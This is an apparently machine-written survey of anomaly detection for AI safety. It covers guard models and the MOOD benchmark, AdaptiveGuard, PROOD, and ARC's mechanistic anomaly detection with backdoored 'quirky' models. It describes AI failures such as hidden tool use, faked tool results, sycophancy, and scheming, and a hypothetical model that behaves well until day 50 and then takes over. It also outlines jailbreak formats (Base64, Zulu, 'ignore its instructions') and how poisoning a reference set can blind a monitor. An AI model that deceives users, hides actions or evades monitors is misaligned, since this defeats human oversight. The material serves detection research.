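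Attackers who do not know about the detector are easier to stop, because they look only for an input that fools the classifier and evade the detector only by chance. A detector can do well against them without contradicting the theorem. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on one kind of attack and remained effective against four others. Because it was trained on attacks, it is closer to a primary detector than to an anomaly detector, but the result suggests that different attacks leave similar traces when nobody tries to hide them.

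A detector that misses some attacks may also deter attackers who lose money when they fail. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) models an attacker who earns money from each success and loses money on each failure. If a success brings in $100 and a failure costs $25, attacking is profitable only if more than one attempt in five succeeds. A detector that stops 85 per cent of attempts would cause the attacker to lose an average of $6.25 per attempt. But if failures and attempts cost nothing, the attacker can keep trying.

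Failed attempts often have consequences in practice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that a flagged query can lead the operator to limit an account, block it or have a person review it. Even attacks designed to be stealthy needed a few hundred flagged queries, which would give the operator plenty of warning if someone connected them. This protection disappears if attackers have their own copy of the detector, since they can practise in private until they find an input that works.

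The theorem favours detectors by counting every rejection of an altered input as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a system may then reject many slightly altered inputs it could have classified correctly. They assign a larger penalty to rejecting an input the less it has changed, and train a classifier to take this into account. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced total loss by at least 7.3 per cent compared with earlier methods. Unnecessary rejections matter particularly if an attacker wants to stop the system working, since every false alarm then helps the attacker.

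### Anomaly detectors for medical models

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses an anomaly detector to protect models that make predictions about patients. In its main example, a glucose monitor sends a reading to a phone about every five minutes, and a neural network predicts the patient's future glucose level. The phone then recommends a dose of insulin. An attacker who raises the readings could cause the patient to take unnecessary insulin and develop dangerously low blood sugar. The detector checks each reading before the network uses it. If a reading is flagged, the patient can review it or the device can measure again.

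A detector trained on all patients treats a very broad range of readings as normal. Some patients with diabetes often have high glucose without any attack, so a false high reading does not stand out. ROAST tries to solve this by choosing which patients' data to train on. It simulates an attack on each patient and measures the impact as the squared change in the readings, weighted by how strongly that measurement is associated with the outcome. It then divides the patients into two groups by how the impact varies over time, and trains the detector on the group with the lower impact. In the glucose data, this group was three of the 12 patients.

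Training the detector only on these steadier patients could make it too strict and cause false alarms for everyone else. ROAST therefore also trains it on simulated attacks on the same patients, which somewhat widens the region it treats as normal.

Elnawawy and colleagues tested the method on predicting glucose levels, deaths in hospital and sepsis. Compared with training on everyone's normal data, it raised recall by an average of 16.2 per cent against attackers with limited knowledge of the medical model, and by 3.93 per cent against attackers with full knowledge of it. These are relative increases, and they varied widely, from none to 89.8 per cent for one detector on the hospital deaths data.

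The results against attackers with full knowledge show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms:

| Detector | Average gain in recall | Precision with ordinary training | Precision with ROAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (distance to similar readings) | 9.90% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| One-class SVM (a boundary around the training data) | 1.88% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MAD-GAN (a network that models several measurements over time) | none | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |

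The detector with the largest gain in recall also lost the most precision, going from about two false alarms for every three correct ones to about three for every two. In the tests with limited knowledge, precision fell in only one of nine cases, by about 5 per cent. When the detectors were trained without the more vulnerable patients, average recall for those patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but the detectors still missed nearly three in ten attacks on them.

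False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. For most of the detectors, Elnawawy and colleagues set the threshold at or near the median score of the training data, because half of ROAST's training data consists of attacks. They used the same setting for ordinary training, which includes no attacks, so those detectors flag about half of the normal readings they learned from. At one reading every five minutes, that would be about 144 false alarms a day for each patient. A hospital would need a much higher threshold, and the gain in recall might be different at that threshold. Attacks would surely also be rarer than in the tests, which would lower precision.

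Some of the simulated attacks were also easy to spot. In the hospital deaths data, the attacker set pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute, although the highest rate on record was 130. An upper limit between 130 and 150 would have caught these attacks without flagging any normal reading.

None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the anomaly detector. Even those with "full knowledge" knew only the medical model. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who accounted for the detector could lower its recall, but they leave testing this to future work. The attacker they describe has already broken into the patient's phone and might well notice there that the system keeps asking for certain readings again.

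## Language-model safety classifiers combined with anomaly detectors

Guard models can fail without any attack when a language model misbehaves in a way that the guard's training data did not cover. It is hard to measure how often this happens because developers train guard models on very large collections of harmful conversations. To be sure of testing a guard on something outside its training data, a researcher would need to find several entirely new kinds of language-model failure, and developers would probably train the next version on those too. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a narrow set of conversations that left out seven well-known kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

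### How MOOD works

The guard models train on 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from an existing public collection. One language model wrote the replies, with instructions to be more or less harmful, and another scored how harmful each reply was. Those scores divide the conversations into safe and unsafe.

Four of the held-out failures involve unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a cipher
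- missing tools, in which the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded, as with the to-do list
- hidden tool use, in which the assistant makes a call that nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger, and does not mention it
- insecure code, in which the assistant answers a programming question with code that has a security hole

Three involve ordinary prompts and unusual replies:

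- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to hide it
- extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- controlling, in which the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour

The underlying language models may well have read about some of these failures during pretraining on general text. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models mostly learn which behaviour is acceptable in later training. They also had a judge model search a sample of the guard model's training set for each failure. The judge flagged controlling replies in 7.8 per cent of the sample and each of the other failures in less than 3 per cent. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to judge errors, but the guard model also catches controlling replies more often than any other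 failure, so they may be less novel than the others.

At the usual false positive rate of 1 per cent, about 22 of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations score above the threshold.

Feng and colleagues combine the detectors in the softer form of a parallel arrangement, with a weight *λ* on the anomaly score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

The weight *λ* is necessary because Mahalanobis distances in these models typically lie between 50 and 100, while the guard's raw scores are much smaller. Its value is the largest that does not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The seven held-out failures are not used to choose *λ*, so they remain a fair test.

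A hypothetical example shows what the rule prevents. Suppose a familiar kind of harmful conversation has a guard score of 4 and a distance of 60, while safe conversations have guard scores of about −2 and distances of up to 80. With *λ* = 0.1, the harmful conversation scores 10 and the safe ones score at most 6, so a threshold of 9 separates them. With *λ* = 1, the harmful conversation scores 64 and some safe ones score 78. The distance now outweighs the guard score, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the safe conversations also misses the harmful one.

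Because the threshold applies to the sum, the combined monitor raises no more false alarms on familiar conversations than the guard model alone. Any extra false alarms come from harmless but unfamiliar conversations.

### What the anomaly scores added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Test conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
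|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
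| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar harmful conversations, which the guard model already handles well. On the seven held-out failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3 to 39.2 per cent. Jailbreaks contribute the most to this gain. For insecure code and both kinds of tool deception, even the best combination misses more than 90 per cent of cases.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it performs poorly on tool deception, where only a few tokens are surprising. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls the only available tool, a mortgage calculator, with a loan of 50,000. In a sycophantic example, a large share of the tokens are unexpected because the assistant spends a whole paragraph praising the "boldness and decisiveness" of a user who claims to have murdered 13 people. A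 score based on only the most surprising tokens might catch more tool deception, but it would probably also react to rare names and typing errors.

The Mahalanobis score depends heavily on which activations it uses. The score in the table uses the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. With activations from the original pretrained model, average recall was between 39.3 and 40.0 per cent, hardly better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues think training gathers the relevant information at the last token because the guard classifies the conversation from there. But this training may also discard differences between conversations that don't help separate safe from unsafe ones, and the anomaly score cannot recover them.

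They found some evidence of this when they plotted the activations of a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the sycophantic and controlling conversations lay close to it. They report that the Mahalanobis score helped most with failures far from the line, but they measured this by the relative increase in recall. Recall on insecure code, which is far from the line, rose from 0.0 to 3.2 per cent, an infinite relative increase. Recall on sycophancy rose from 55.7 to 62.2 per cent, about twice the gain in percentage points.

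Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models and took the highest of their five scores. They hoped the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would give a high score. However, the scores were highly correlated, probably because all five models had learned from the same data, so the extra models helped little. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise too. Average recall fell slightly, to 37.1 per cent.

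### Would a better guard model do as well?

Feng and colleagues report that a small guard model with anomaly detection matches or beats one 20 times larger, but their results support this for the Qwen2.5 family and not for Gemma 2. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and both anomaly scores has an average recall of 36.7 per cent, against 36.0 per cent for the guard model with 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model with both scores reaches 34.8 per cent, against 40.4 per cent for the largest guard model alone.

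Even the Qwen2.5 result depends heavily on scheming, where the small combined monitor has a recall of 43.3 per cent and the large guard model only 24.8 per cent. The small guard model reaches 35.8 per cent without any anomaly score, so most of that advantage comes from the large model's poor performance. On controlling replies, the large guard model does better by 12 points. The comparison shows that anomaly scores can improve a monitor with little extra computation, since the Mahalanobis score reuses activations that the guard has already computed. It doesn't establish how far anomaly detection can substitute for a larger model in general.

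A simpler alternative to adding a second detector is to lower the guard model's threshold. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the Gemma 2 9B guard alone reaches an average recall of 44.1 per cent, nearly as high as the combined monitor at 1 per cent. Operators who can accept twice as many false alarms could therefore get most of the benefit without a second detector. The second detector also helps less at lower false positive rates. At 0.5 per cent, both anomaly scores together raise recall only from 33.7 to 35.5 per cent, although that threshold rests on about 11 safe conversations and is rather uncertain.

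*Reflex-Guard* (2026), a paper about a small classifier for prompts, shows how much the threshold can matter. The classifier caught none of 60 prompts from an unfamiliar attack at its default threshold of 0.25, but it caught all 60 at 0.03, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. The attack prompts had scored higher than the harmless ones, but still below the default threshold. However, an operator who has never seen the attack would not know how far to lower the threshold, and no threshold can separate a harmful conversation from a safe one if the classifier gives both the same score.

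More varied training data is probably the strongest alternative to anomaly scores. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven held-out failures and tested them on the remaining one. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall over the seven failures was 51.8 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for the original guard with both anomaly scores. Recall rose to 81.6 per cent on scheming and 40.7 per cent on hidden tool use. The anomaly scores did better only on jailbreaks and, by a small margin, on sycophancy and controlling replies.

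Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the failures. A guard trained on one kind of tool deception will do better on the other kind. To account for this, Feng and colleagues also trained a separate guard model on each failure and counted a conversation as caught if any of the guards trained on the other failures flagged it. A single guard trained on all six failures did much better than these combined guards on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most others. They conclude that varied data does not reliably prepare a guard model for new failures. That seems right, but it does not show how much an anomaly detector would add to a guard already trained on varied data, as most guards in use are.

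### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and left the thresholds unchanged.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
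| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Suppose a service handles 10,000 harmless conversations, of which 100 are in Swahili. The Mahalanobis-distance monitor flags about 99 of the 9,900 familiar conversations and 98 of the Swahili ones. So the 1 per cent of conversations in Swahili account for about half of the false alarms, and nearly all of these conversations are reviewed or blocked.

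Adding only 20 harmless Swahili samples to the reference set removed most of these alarms. A simplified calculation shows how so few can have such a large effect. Suppose that *N* reference conversations vary by a standard deviation of *σ* in some direction of the activation space, and that Swahili conversations lie at a distance *δ* from the mean in that direction. Adding *m* of them increases the variance by about (*m*/*N*)*δ*². If we ignore the small shift in the mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new Swahili conversation in this direction becomes

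$$d^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\frac{m}{N}\delta^2} < \frac{N}{m}$$

With *N* = 40,000, *σ* = 0.01 and *δ* = 1, the distance falls from 100 to about 41 after 20 additions, and to 14 after 200. After *m* additions, the conversations' distance in this direction cannot exceed √(*N*/*m*), however far away they were at first.

The calculation also suggests why the repair may work less well elsewhere. Twenty samples are enough when all the new conversations differ from the norm in the same direction, which is plausible for translations of the same kind of conversation into one language. Real Swahili speakers would also raise new topics and mix in English words. Other harmless but unusual inputs, such as a pasted legal contract, a poem or an error log, have less in common, so samples of one kind would help little with the others. The developer would have to notice and repair each kind separately,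 and nobody knows how many there would be. Even after the repair, the false positive rate for Swahili was more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations.

A more serious gap is that Feng and colleagues did not test harmful Swahili conversations after the repair. Before the repair, the Mahalanobis score would probably have flagged them along with the harmless ones, but now the guard model has to catch them. The guard flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, perhaps because it handles Swahili well, or perhaps because it gives a low score to anything in Swahili. Recall was unchanged at 44.8 per cent, but this does not show which explanation is right, because none of the harmful test sets is in Swahili.

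Rating certainty in words could avoid some of these false alarms. Feng and colleagues asked a language model trained to follow instructions how sure it was that each conversation was acceptable, and combined its answer with the guard's score. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised average recall to 41.2 per cent and flagged only 1.1 per cent of the Swahili conversations. But the certainty rating was unreliable by itself, with a recall of less than 1 per cent on four of the six models they tried.

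Good results across languages can hide the same problem. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe English texts and report that it performs almost equally well in more than 14 languages. For each language, they measure how well the detector separates harmful texts in that language from safe texts, but they take the safe texts from their held-out collection rather than from the same language. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would therefore do very well on their Japanese test.

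The detector's other results vary considerably with the type of harm. To catch 95 per cent of the offensive posts in one social-media collection, the better version had to flag only 2 per cent of safe texts. For two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct, it had to flag well over half. Offensive posts differ from ordinary requests in both style and content, whereas a harmful request can look much like a harmless one. The detector also had to flag at least 22 per cent of the safe prompts in a test that uses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

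### AdaptiveGuard: updating after an alarm

Developers can also use flagged cases to improve the guard model. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this purpose, designed with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customers can ask an AI assistant questions. A malicious customer might, for example, tell the assistant to ignore its instructions and explain how to drive through a toll point without paying.

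Existing guard models often miss harmful requests when the user disguises them. In a preliminary test by Yang and colleagues, Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, caught 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful prompts but 12 per cent of the same prompts converted to Base64. Base64 encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller classifier, built on the language model GPT-2, that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It also computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. It uses the smaller distance, so a prompt counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. Prompts with known kinds of harm therefore count as familiar, and only the classifier can catch them. MOOD's reference set, by contrast, contains only safe conversations.

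However, Yang and colleagues did use attacks to train the detector, with 17,176 jailbreak prompts helping to separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. They tested it on 1,050 prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak and 954 plainly worded prompts, some safe and some unsafe. Recall was 95.5 per cent and precision was 96.8 per cent.

These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5 per cent of the plainly worded prompts, although the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of the training prompts. Precision looks excellent because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would give a precision of just under 3 per cent.

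When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt as unfamiliar, it uses that prompt to update its classifier. It does this with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the classifier is less likely to lose what it learned earlier. For each jailbreak, Yang and colleagues supplied about 50 flagged prompts one at a time and measured recall on 50 others. The classifier reached its best recall after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard updated in the same way.

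Base64 prompts and prompts translated into Zulu took longer. When one copy of the classifier learned all ten jailbreaks in succession, it reached 100 per cent recall on each. If it stopped learning each jailbreak once recall reached 95 per cent, final recall was 86 per cent for Base64 and 92 per cent for Zulu. On plainly worded prompts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the updates changed all the parameters.

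This is impressively fast, but the experiment leaves out the step of deciding which flagged prompts are unsafe before updating. All 992 prompts available for the updates were jailbreaks, so "unsafe" was always the correct label. In use, harmless prompts would also be flagged, and at a precision of 3 per cent they would greatly outnumber the attacks. If the system labelled every flagged prompt "unsafe", it would mostly learn to block harmless prompts.

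Yang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64 either. A classifier that has seen Zulu only in attacks could reach perfect recall by learning that Zulu is unsafe, and its F1 score on English prompts would not reveal this. The Swahili repair has the opposite weakness, because the detector saw only harmless examples and could succeed by learning that Swahili is normal.

### PROOD: using the reply to judge the prompt

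Whoever labels a flagged case has to decide what the user meant, and the prompt alone may not be enough. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a child. This could be a violent request or a programmer's question about stopping a "child process", a program that another program has started. The assistant's reply usually makes clear which it was.

PROOD represents the prompt and the reply as two lists of numbers and joins them into one, *z*. For a category such as "harmful or illegal", a language model writes 200 prompts that belong to the category and 200 that do not, along with replies to all of them. The method then fits a Gaussian distribution to each group and compares how probable each makes the new case:

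$$\Lambda(z) = \log\frac{p_{+}(z)}{p_{-}(z)}$$

Here *p*<sub>+</sub> is the distribution for the category and *p*<sub>−</sub> the distribution for everything else. A high Λ means the case probably belongs to the category. PROOD can recalculate Λ after each token of the reply and often classify it within the first 20 tokens, so the system could cut off a harmful reply before it is finished.

A few hundred examples are too few to estimate how every pair of numbers varies together. A full covariance matrix would have more than 8 million entries, and when Tint tried to use one, the F1 score was zero. PROOD keeps only the variances and the covariance between each number for the prompt and the matching number for the reply. A Mahalanobis detector that starts from a small reference set would have the same problem estimating a full matrix.

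On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests partly disguised with junk text, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, against 0.871 for COOD, an earlier method that uses only the prompt. The methods also score text differently, so PROOD's use of the reply may not explain the whole difference. Tint applied COOD's scoring method to what appear to be prompts and replies together, with an F1 score of 0.922. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the reply.

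PROOD is closer to a primary detector than to an anomaly detector, although its name refers to out-of-distribution detection. Tint acknowledges that someone has to name each category and generate examples of it in advance, so a harm nobody has thought of has no category. It could still help sort cases an anomaly detector has flagged. But replies can also mislead, as in the to-do list example, where only the tool's error message reveals the lie.

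### Who labels the flagged cases?

The guard model is a poor choice to label these cases because it has already judged the most important ones to be safe. Human reviewers are more reliable but can examine only a limited number. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a service with a million conversations a day would send them about 10,000 harmless ones daily, even if users never did anything new.

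A larger language model could label more cases, but it needs a definition of what to look for. The judge in MOOD used written rules for each failure. In one controlling conversation, a user asks for the meanest way to end a relationship, and the assistant recommends humiliating the partner in public. The judge labelled this "not controlling" because the rules required subtle malice and this was open. That followed the rules, but an automatic system that treated "not controlling" as "safe" would add the conversation to the reference set. The benchmark's own labels also contain errors, such as an ordinary reply about a parmesan puff recipe in its collection of extreme sycophancy.

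Errors like these matter because a few examples can change what counts as normal. If 20 harmless samples can make Swahili look familiar, 20 mislabelled attacks might do the same for a new kind of jailbreak. The limit of √(*N*/*m*) applies to any group of similar conversations, harmful or not. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the effect of attacks in the reference set, so the size of this risk is unknown.

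An attacker may not even need a labelling error. Suppose someone sends a few dozen requests for recipes in Base64. The detector flags them, and a reviewer correctly labels them harmless and adds them to the reference set. The detector now treats Base64 as normal, so the attacker can send a harmful request in Base64 with less risk of an alarm. The early literature on intrusion detection describes the same weakness in profiles that adapt to recent behaviour.

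Attackers could also exploit the updates to the guard model. If they sent many attacks in Zulu, an automatically updated guard model might learn to block everyone who writes in Zulu. Labelling the attacks correctly would not prevent this if the training data contained no harmless Zulu prompts.

Developers could reduce both risks by collecting harmless and harmful examples of each new format before they update anything. For Swahili, they could machine-translate MOOD's 784 familiar harmful conversations, as Feng and colleagues did with the safe ones, and check whether the guard model catches them. If it does, they can add harmless Swahili to the reference set with little loss of protection. If it does not, they should first train the guard on both harmful and harmless Swahili, and accept the false alarms until it can tell the two apart.

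## Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Mahalanobis detector in MOOD flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili because the conversations were unlike its reference set. But a language model may well answer a question in Swahili much as it would in English, in which case the unfamiliar language is no cause for concern. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore tries to detect when a model produced its output for an unusual reason, even if the output itself looks normal.

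The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. Paul Christiano set it out in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. "ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to output the information it has about a situation that people cannot check for themselves.

### The diamond in the vault

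Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner accepts a plan for guarding the diamond only if the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. This check fails if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it, because the model then correctly predicts the same picture as if the diamond had stayed.

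ARC starts from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and people are confident that it is really there. The first step is to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why the model predicts such a specific pattern, with millions of pixels in the right places and several cameras in agreement. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. The second step is to check whether this normal reason also accounts for each new prediction of a diamond.

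Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber made the fake to match. The normal reason no longer applies, even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. A detector that worked as ARC hopes would flag this case without any description of fakes or robbers.

An ordinary input can trigger an abnormal mechanism. Suppose someone has secretly trained an assistant to insult software engineers. A prompt with an engineer's biography looks much like one with a teacher's, but the model handles it differently from any trusted case. Conversely, a new input may trigger only normal mechanisms. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If the model adds them by the same method, the detector should not flag the input.

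### Telling good reasons from bad ones

A trusted set may contain a little unnoticed tampering, which a full explanation of the model's predictions would then include among the reasons. ARC therefore chooses a small number *ε*, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to account for it.

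The figures in this example are invented.

| Reason that the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 29.95% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.05% |

Let *ε* be 0.1 per cent. The first two reasons account for 99.95 per cent of the trusted cases, so they could be the only good reasons. They do not account for a new case of tampering, so the detector flags it. A new case explained by a locked door passes, because no set of reasons that excludes the door accounts for 99.9 per cent of the trusted cases. However, the detector cannot distinguish rare good reasons from rare bad ones, so it would also flag guard dogs if a dog had scared off the thief in 0.05 per cent of the trusted cases.

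ARC considers false alarms of this kind manageable, but expects more serious ones when the model does something new and useful. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, a new defence against a thief is as abnormal as tampering. In a comment on Christiano's Alignment Forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Vaniver argued that important cases are typically like this. A new cancer drug cannot cure patients "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may be healthy for a new one.

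To make this distinction, ARC suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In an interview with Filan, Xu gives an example in which the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor reports it half the time. Independent sensors would both report it only a quarter of the time, but these do so half the time because the same diamond sets off both. With a new defence, the diamond still causes both reports, whereas a thief who tampers with each sensor separately makes them agree for a different reason. ARC had set this idea aside until it had a better definition of "explanation".

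### Can a deceptive model act for the same reason throughout?

ARC also hopes to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos but aims to maximise the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training to survive, then later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would make more paperclips. If the detector flags the first false prediction, the operator can shut the model down and retrain it, though ARC concedes that this may be too late when the stakes are high.

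One objection is that the model makes both kinds of prediction for the same reason, which is to produce more paperclips. Filan put a similar case to Xu. Suppose that every day a model follows a plan to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and that its training covers only the first 40 days. When it takes over on day 50, it is still following the plan it followed during training.

Xu replied that a good explanation of the model's behaviour in training has to include its check of the date. The model behaved well because the check always found that it was before day 50. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer accounts for what the model does. Christiano gave much the same answer to Vikrant Varma, who suggested that deceptive reasoning would already be part of the normal reason for the model's behaviour. One could replace the model's decision about whether to lie with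 a constant, "tell the truth", and still account for everything it did in training. This simpler explanation fails as soon as the model lies, so the detector flags the lie.

Both replies require the bad choice to be absent, or extremely rare, in the trusted set, and both create false alarms, as Xu acknowledged. A model trained before 2024 has never processed a date in 2024, so the year is another constant that changes. Such false alarms do little harm if new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, because something entirely new should then turn up only about once in a million cases. They are more common in real use, where the distribution shifts, for example when a new year begins.

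A broader definition of "the same reason" would reduce the false alarms but make deception harder to detect. Filan pointed out that someone who learns chess is still reasoning, at a high level, as they always have. If that counts as the same mechanism, an AI's waiting for a chance to take over might count too.

Ramana Kumar raised a different problem in the comments. The model's internal concept of a persisting object might match ours on the trusted set but diverge later. The normal reason would then still explain the picture of the diamond after the diamond was gone. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example, but agreed that nobody could settle the question without a precise definition of an explanation. ARC also warned that finding explanations for a large model may be impossible. The replies to these objections show that some descriptions of a model's reasoning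 would expose a change of behaviour, but they don't show that an algorithm could find those descriptions without also flagging harmless changes such as the New Year.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers can test practical methods without settling the theory. ARC recommended starting with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The tester knows which cases use the abnormal mechanism, so they can easily check whether a detector works. The detector also receives the triggered input, which should make the task far easier than inspecting a model for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

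Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), working with EleutherAI, an AI research group, ran a similar test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In one task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 comes to 36. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so a detector cannot rely on mistakes alone.

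In an earlier version of the experiment, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name "Alice". EleutherAI reported very good results on that version, but performance fell on several tasks when it used a wider range of names. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. They fitted the detectors to cases with four of the Alice-like names, taken from the easiest quarter of the questions. They then tested them on the hardest quarter, using the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names. All the test cases were new to the detectors, which had to flag only the Bob ones.

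Most of the detectors used the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations or a similar measure. One alternative, the local outlier factor, checks whether a case has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have. Another group of detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much replacing a component's output with its average would change the model's answer. Attribution comes a little closer to ARC's idea of a reason because it indicates which components affect the answer.

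### What AUROC measures

Johnston and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

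Suppose three Bob cases score 9, 7 and 3, and two Alice cases score 5 and 2. The Bob case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a Bob case and an Alice case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, but it can hide large differences at low false positive rates. Consider two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9:

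- The first gives 10 per cent of normal cases higher scores than any anomalous case, and ranks all the others correctly. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, its recall is zero.
- The second gives 80 per cent of anomalous cases higher scores than any normal case, and scores the remaining 20 per cent no better than chance. At the same false positive rate, its recall is about 80 per cent.

An operator who can review few alarms would find the first detector useless and the second one very helpful.

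### Strong on arithmetic, weak elsewhere

The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, and the best result for each task. The best results somewhat overstate the performance an operator could expect, since the operator would have to choose a detector without knowing which would perform best.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
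|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
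| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors work well on arithmetic for both models, but on the other tasks their average performance for Llama is close to chance. Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because there was hardly any abnormal behaviour to detect. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on questions about hemispheres, science or whether one sentence follows from another.

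It did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly. The population task has a flaw, because the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice cases and never in the hard ones. But the task had the same flaw for Mistral, on which the detectors averaged 0.91, so this can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The team found the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

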